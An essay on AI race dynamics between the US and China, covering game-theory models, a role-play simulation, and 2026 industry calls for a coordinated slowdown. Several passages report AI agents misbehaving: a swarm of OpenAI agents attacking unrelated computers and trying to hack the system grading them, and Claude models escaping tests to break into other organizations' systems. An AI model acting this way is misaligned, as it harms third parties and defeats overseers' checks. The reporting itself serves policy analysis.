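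*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, which rules out a permanent ban. In its model, countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks seem larger than the benefits, countries may still speed up, but cooperation is more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that existential risks could create conditions for cooperation as they accumulate. In both models, cooperation becomes easier as the shared danger grows.

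### What players did in a simulated race

People may not behave as mathematical models assume, so some researchers have used role-playing games to study AI races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. On each turn, which covered about two years, every team chose two policy actions and divided up its AI research effort, sometimes in secret. A facilitator decided what happened next, often by rolling dice.

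No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI in the game because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. The company teams told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. Some players did pause before anyone reached AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

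Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. But several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn, so the race could be dangerous even when it didn't produce just one winner.

The facilitators came to think that a good outcome usually required an agreement that let each country keep its system of government. Such an agreement would lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the loser would have less to fear. But the players found it hard to guarantee that the winner would honor the agreement.

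These games are weak evidence about real governments. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper with one colleague. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules set victory conditions for each team, and unlike a real president, the players didn't have to live with the results. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, including those who played China's leaders.

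Gruetzemacher and colleagues also had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether a winner-take-all belief caused the racing. Researchers could test this by telling half the groups that the leader will keep its advantage forever and the other half that followers usually catch up. If the belief matters, the groups told that the advantage is permanent should take more risks.

### How the belief could come true

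Suppose neither the United States nor China is racing to superintelligence or wants to. American officials become convinced, through an honest mistake, that China is racing, and they start a crash program. Chinese officials see the program, conclude that the United States wants to dominate them, and start their own. The Americans now have the evidence of a Chinese program that they lacked at the beginning.

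The stag hunt shows why this could happen quickly. A government that is 50% confident its rival will hold back should pause if it needs 29% confidence to do so and race if it needs 80%, the two thresholds in the earlier example. When its rival announces that the winner will rule the world, the government's confidence falls because it has less reason to trust the rival, and at the same time the confidence it needs rises because it has more reason to fear losing.

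Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative becomes widely accepted, and they argue that a race would expose the United States to three risks. If China speeds up, it will be hard to show that American talk of a race was the cause, because better AI would give China other reasons to invest.

If the winner of an AI race takes everything, provoking a capable rival that had not been trying to win would be a very serious mistake, because the United States could lose.

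A race could also start a war. Inspectors can't count AI capability as they can missiles, so each side might expect to win. A government that feared a sudden shift in power might attack before the shift happened. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over its data centers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that war has been markedly more likely when existing rivals were in an arms race. Countries that expect a war also buy more weapons, however, so the arms races may not have caused the wars. The paper calls the added risk of a great-power war uncertain and possibly modest.

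The last risk, which Rendall and colleagues consider potentially the worst, is that people lose control of AI. A race leaves less time, money and staff for safety research, and it encourages secrecy. The least careful developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. The danger is greater if a decisive advantage is possible. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage is more likely to come from extremely fast improvement in AI than from gradual gains, and fast improvement would leave little time to find and fix mistakes.

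Governments could reduce this last risk without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States could likewise share methods for controlling AI, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

### Would a wide lead leave time for safety?

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. He argues that the United States should race hard because a lead would give it time to spend on safety. In a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver."

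Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports Aschenbrenner. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that taking every precaution would delay a project by a year, and the leader is three months ahead, roughly the gap between the best public American and Chinese models. If e is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the chance is 50%. To be completely safe, the leader needs a lead of twelve months if e is 1, or six months if e is 0.5.

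The percentages should not be taken literally, but in this model halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Only the follower's enmity matters, because it determines how far the leader can slow down before the follower takes a desperate risk to overtake it. An American lead would therefore improve safety more if Chinese leaders thought they could live with an American victory. American promises to dominate the world would reduce the time that the lead was supposed to provide.

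In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether equal rivals would have trusted each other. In the winner-take-all case, if losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, two equal countries that trust each other can both pause, with no risk of disaster. If they don't trust each other, they race and face a 15% risk. If one country instead has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever its rival does. The follower races because it has little chance otherwise. It overtakes the leader 38% of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is about 6%.

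So a lead is safer than an even race but less safe than an agreement between equals. If the lead is wide enough that the leader would win 99% of the time, the risk falls below 1%. Aschenbrenner is right that a very wide lead could be quite safe, at least if the leader uses it.

Neither model includes what it takes to get so far ahead. If both countries speed up, they may reach superintelligence sooner with the same gap between them. A rival may also respond to a growing lead with theft or an attack, and Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

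- China might not realize what is at stake, but then the United States has no reason to race.
- The United States might hide its progress, but its data centers and electricity use would be hard to conceal.
- China might think it could still win, but then the race is too close to leave time for safety.

They leave out the real possibility that China would accept defeat because attacking a nuclear-armed country seemed even worse. But the United States would be relying on its rival to stay calm while losing a contest they both believed would decide everything.

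The leader must also be willing to slow down. If its officials believe that even a month's delay could make them lose everything, they are unlikely to spend six months on safety, however far ahead they are.

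## What happened when AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies backed him the same day. President Trump and the Speaker of the House rejected the idea, partly because they were worried about China. Amodei shared that worry and gave it as the reason to limit how much the industry slowed down. By December the companies had accepted some outside checks on their safety work, but they were still releasing more powerful models every few weeks.

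### The week before the essay

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The first post had 172 million views. According to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026), David Sacks and others said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that want government controls on AI. Coxon said he had acted on his own.

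Other insiders had already asked for a slower pace. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

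Amodei therefore joined a campaign that was already under way, and the title of his piece echoes the letter. Some of the letter's signers work for him, which gave him a reason to speak up that was unrelated to China or his competitors.

### Two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which supports his claim.

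His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The time frame is his own judgment. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his.

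Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

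He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
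3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone is complying.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". In his view, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes it, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He also wants to keep export controls to make the lead last longer. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead for safety, except that Amodei wants the leading companies to coordinate how they use it.

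A three-month lead over China doesn't give safety researchers much extra time on its own. Suppose American and Chinese developers would otherwise progress at the same speed, and the Americans slow down by a quarter. After a year, the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, China has caught up, and safety researchers have gained three months. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. If American companies could reach a dangerous level of AI in two years but slow down to take three, China must also slow down by at least a quarter, or it will get there first.

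Chip shortages or an agreement might slow China that much. China might also slow down without either if its companies stay close mainly by copying American models, because slower American progress would hold them back too. The lead would then last longer than in the example. Amodei could therefore be right that America would not lose its lead by pacing. But that depends on why China is only three months behind, and outsiders can't be sure of the reason.

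Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument vague. He quotes Amodei's claim that the Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks which capability would allow this, how large the lead would have to be, and who would make the drones. These are good questions, since China's advantage in factories might matter more than a few months' difference between models.

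He also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI might escape American control but would stay obedient to China. This is unfair, because Amodei says in the same passage that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks too. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks is stranger, since he wrote the essay partly because they had failed to prevent them.

### What the other leaders agreed to

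Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "Dario is right." Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Musk also repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, so the delay was not a response to Amodei.

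Romoser and colleagues report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they supported a coordinated industry slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Neither source names Mark Zuckerberg as a supporter, and a month earlier he had opposed any policy that would delay American models by even a month.

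The leaders endorsed a coordinated slowdown, meaning that their companies would slow down if rivals did and could keep going at full speed until then. In a stag hunt, where holding back is the best choice once the others hold back, a sincere player would make this offer. But a player who planned to race regardless would have just as much reason to make it, since the others might slow down first.

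### Objections about China

The objections about China rest on different beliefs. Some would be much weaker if a country that fell behind could catch up later.

Four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one of the clearest statements of the belief in a permanent winner. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. He also said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI. Both remarks make sense only if the United States could not recover.

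In October, Bessent criticized AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Amodei said in his own essay that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, so an argument for beating China had become part of the case for slowing down.

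Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", is harder to classify because it could mean a permanent victory or a temporary one. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said he wanted to keep the American lead and that winning would help address AI's risks. He also didn't believe the warnings, which he said were about "things that won't happen". Trump called the danger "a hoax" in a phone call that Nvidia's Jensen Huang took on stage at a conference. If he thinks the danger is imaginary, he would have no reason to slow down even if China had no AI industry, so his opposition to a slowdown may depend less on China than his slogan implies.

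House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, with "serious national security implications for every American family", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). This is an argument about ordinary competition, and it could be true without a permanent winner. A six-month American moratorium would turn today's three-month lead into a three-month lag. China has managed with a lag of about that length, so the change would be unwelcome but probably not disastrous, unless whoever was ahead at that point stayed ahead for good.

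Johnson was also arguing against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Johnson wanted independent auditors and more transparency, said companies should slow down if they wished, and expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another". They disagreed mainly about whether the government should require any of this. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member, took a similar middle position in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). She wanted guardrails for children, workers and national security while "making sure China doesn't win".

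The administration had imposed its own delay in June, when it made Anthropic shut down two new models. Garekar reports that the ban lasted a couple of weeks and that officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The officials had to use export control law because the United States has no law on AI safety. An administration that thought every week was decisive would have been reluctant to do this to one of the country's leading AI companies.

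Fear of China predicts little about what someone will recommend. Amodei, Bessent, Johnson and Trump all wanted America to stay ahead. Amodei thought American AI was likely enough to go badly wrong that it was worth giving up part of the lead for safety. Trump thought nothing would go wrong, so giving up any of the lead would be a waste. The public was also split on the question in a Politico poll that month.

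### Objections about motives and cost

Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones, and didn't mention China in his posts. He added that AI companies' wish to slow down wasn't purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The two criticisms conflict if they concern the same rules, because rules that would bankrupt Anthropic can't also entrench it.

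Sacks's charge is plausible. If every company slowed down together, the leading companies, including Anthropic, would keep their lead. But it doesn't explain why Musk agreed, since his company was not leading. The opponents also had interests at stake. Huang, who calls the risks overblown, sells the chips that companies would buy more slowly in a slowdown.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares much of Sacks's suspicion, but it leads him to want more regulation. He thinks Amodei is sincere but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf mainly criticizes the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it.

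Karpf also sees a problem with pay. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators who are paid the same as staff by the company's own backers won't be independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

This is a serious weakness in the first step. Johnson's independent auditors would have the same weakness if the companies paid them. A government could fix it by charging the companies a fee and choosing the evaluators itself. Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment.

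Critics also disagreed about whether Amodei was too soft on China or too hard. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused Amodei of stirring up an AI Cold War and noted that he had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz's criticism was closer to the reaction in Beijing, where officials and state media treated the plan as a way to keep China behind.

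### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways;
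- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord resembles Amodei's first step, though an outside auditor may get much less access than an evaluator who works at the company every day. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which covers part of the second step. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, and none of its four layers limits the speed of AI development. This is presumably why Huang and Zuckerberg could sign alongside Amodei.

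Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership. Two weeks after dismissing the danger as a hoax, Trump endorsed checks on whether AI systems were aligned. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so future federal documents may use the term for ordinary software.

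### A lawsuit and a proposed ban

Sacks had told AI companies to slow down if they wanted and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That is good advice for one company, but it is riskier for several to follow together, because American antitrust law restricts when competitors can agree to limit what they offer customers.

On September 18, five days after Sacks's post, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, and it isn't obvious that several executives praising the same idea in public counts as one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage any more detailed plan for a slowdown.

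Amodei had already written that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The White House accord is voluntary and can't change antitrust law, so it probably doesn't resolve the legal issue.

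Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and Garekar found no firm plans among congressional leaders for any AI law.

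Johnson's objection is much stronger against this bill than against Amodei's plan, because an American ban would not bind Chinese developers. A supporter could answer that nobody should want to win a race to build something uncontrollable. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi arrived at the White House less than two weeks after the essay appeared. WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026) lists AI safeguards among the subjects of the talks, along with trade and the war in Iran. The two governments had just extended their trade truce by two months. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that by the end of the summit, the leaders agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability".

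The known result on AI was modest. In a November essay, Amodei welcomed steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage more cooperation. He linked to the White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Reuters reported that the two governments had already disagreed about distillation in talks in July.

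A hotline could still be useful. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organizations' systems without permission. If an American AI agent did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could prevent a crisis. Both countries would benefit from that even if each intends to win the AI race. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's work, so it achieves only a small part of Amodei's third step.

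### What the companies had changed by December

Anthropic made the clearest change. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had begun work at the company. He also outlined a law based on five principles. It would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent any company from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier progress more generally. He said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following this framework voluntarily.

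A month before it proposed the speed limits, the company had told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible, because a company that expects to lose if it slows down alone has reason to want a law that slows everyone down. The same law would also suit a company that was ahead and wanted to stay there, so the proposal doesn't reveal which motive is stronger.

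OpenAI's decision to delay its public share offering looks more expensive. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". However, Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay would not necessarily leave it short of money. Whatever Altman believed, the company had an obvious reason to want to look careful, because the *New York Times* had just reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

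Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released stronger models by the middle of November. Releases are an imperfect measure of a slowdown, since a company could launch finished models on schedule while training the next ones more slowly. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace doesn't settle the question either, because the period it covers began several weeks before the essay. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether any company slowed down.

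Amodei still opposed stopping altogether. In the November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would require the United States and China to let each other check what their data centers were doing, and so far they have only taken steps toward telling each other about accidents.
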